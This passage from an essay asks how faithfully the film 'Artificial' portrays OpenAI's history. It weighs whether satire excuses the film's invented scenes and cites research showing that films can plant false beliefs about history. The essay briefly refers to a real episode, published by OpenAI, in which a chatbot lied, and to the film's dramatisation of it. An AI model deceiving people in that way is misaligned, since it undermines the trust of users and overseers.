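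The film's parties could explain the employees' revolt, because people who have drunk and chanted together may well leave with their leader. That explanation can't apply to most of the real staff. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023 and about 770 that November, so at least half of them joined after the holiday party where Sutskever led the chant. These newer employees had known Altman for less than a year, and a pending share sale mattered to many of them.

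### Whether satire excuses the changes

Adams offers the best defence of these additions, arguing that the film is a farce that feels "terrifyingly honest and true" because the real world has become so ridiculous. In the week of the premiere, for example, an art collective put up a fifty-foot bronze Prometheus a few miles from Musk's company town in Texas, apparently without irony. The scene of a billionaire complaining about Grok on his jet seems almost restrained by comparison. Gohil finds it strange to laugh at these people's petty arguments when their decisions matter so much, but a sober film that left out the pettiness would also be inaccurate.

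People who enjoy the film also treat it as history, which is a problem. mxdwn Movies calls it a "true-story drama", and Strange thinks *Authentic* would have been a better title. *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* (Ryan, 2026) praises it for making clear what drives the people behind OpenAI and "how we all wound up here". These are professional critics who know what satire is, and most of the audience will know less about OpenAI than they do.

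Ryan also raises the opposite problem by comparing *Artificial* with Martin Scorsese's *The Wolf of Wall Street*. He still isn't sure whether Scorsese's film mocked its crooked stockbroker or made him look cool. Exaggeration doesn't always hurt its target, and some viewers may leave *Artificial* liking Garfield's Altman more than they should.

In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), psychologist Andrew Butler and colleagues had students read accurate texts about historical events and watch clips from films about the same events. When a clip contradicted the text, students often gave the film's false version in a later test. A general warning that films contain errors didn't prevent this, but a warning about the particular error helped a great deal.

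On that evidence, the film's broadest jokes are probably less likely to mislead viewers than its plausible changes. Few people will take the jet scene as a transcript or believe that OpenAI's engineers partied in their underpants. But viewers have no reason to doubt the film when it shows Hinton preaching safety from the beginning, Google seeing no money in AI, or Sutskever having to fight his colleagues to tell the public about a lying chatbot. Those scenes aren't funny, so calling the film satire doesn't really excuse them.

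Neither Rich nor Guadagnino seems to have said publicly which scenes are made up. When an Italian television host asked Guadagnino in June why people thought the film dangerous, he said he couldn't say much "because we are right in the middle of this situation", according to *Luca Guadagnino Discusses AI After Amazon Drops ‘Artificial’*. He was still looking for a distributor, so his caution was normal and isn't evidence about the film's accuracy.

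The filmmakers may have had more chance to correct errors than the shooting dates suggest. Dark Horizons' *First Trailer* reports that the film underwent reshoots and became "markedly darker" than the original script. If the reshoots came after Neon bought the film at the end of June, Rich could have used the trial testimony and the *New Yorker* investigation, and his departures from them are harder to excuse. That timing would be surprising, though, because several accounts describe the film as finished or nearly finished by then.

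A caption could still help, but it would have to include the specific facts that there was no Zeke and that OpenAI itself published the story of the chatbot's lie. The usual line about fictionalised events is the kind of general warning that didn't work on Butler's students.
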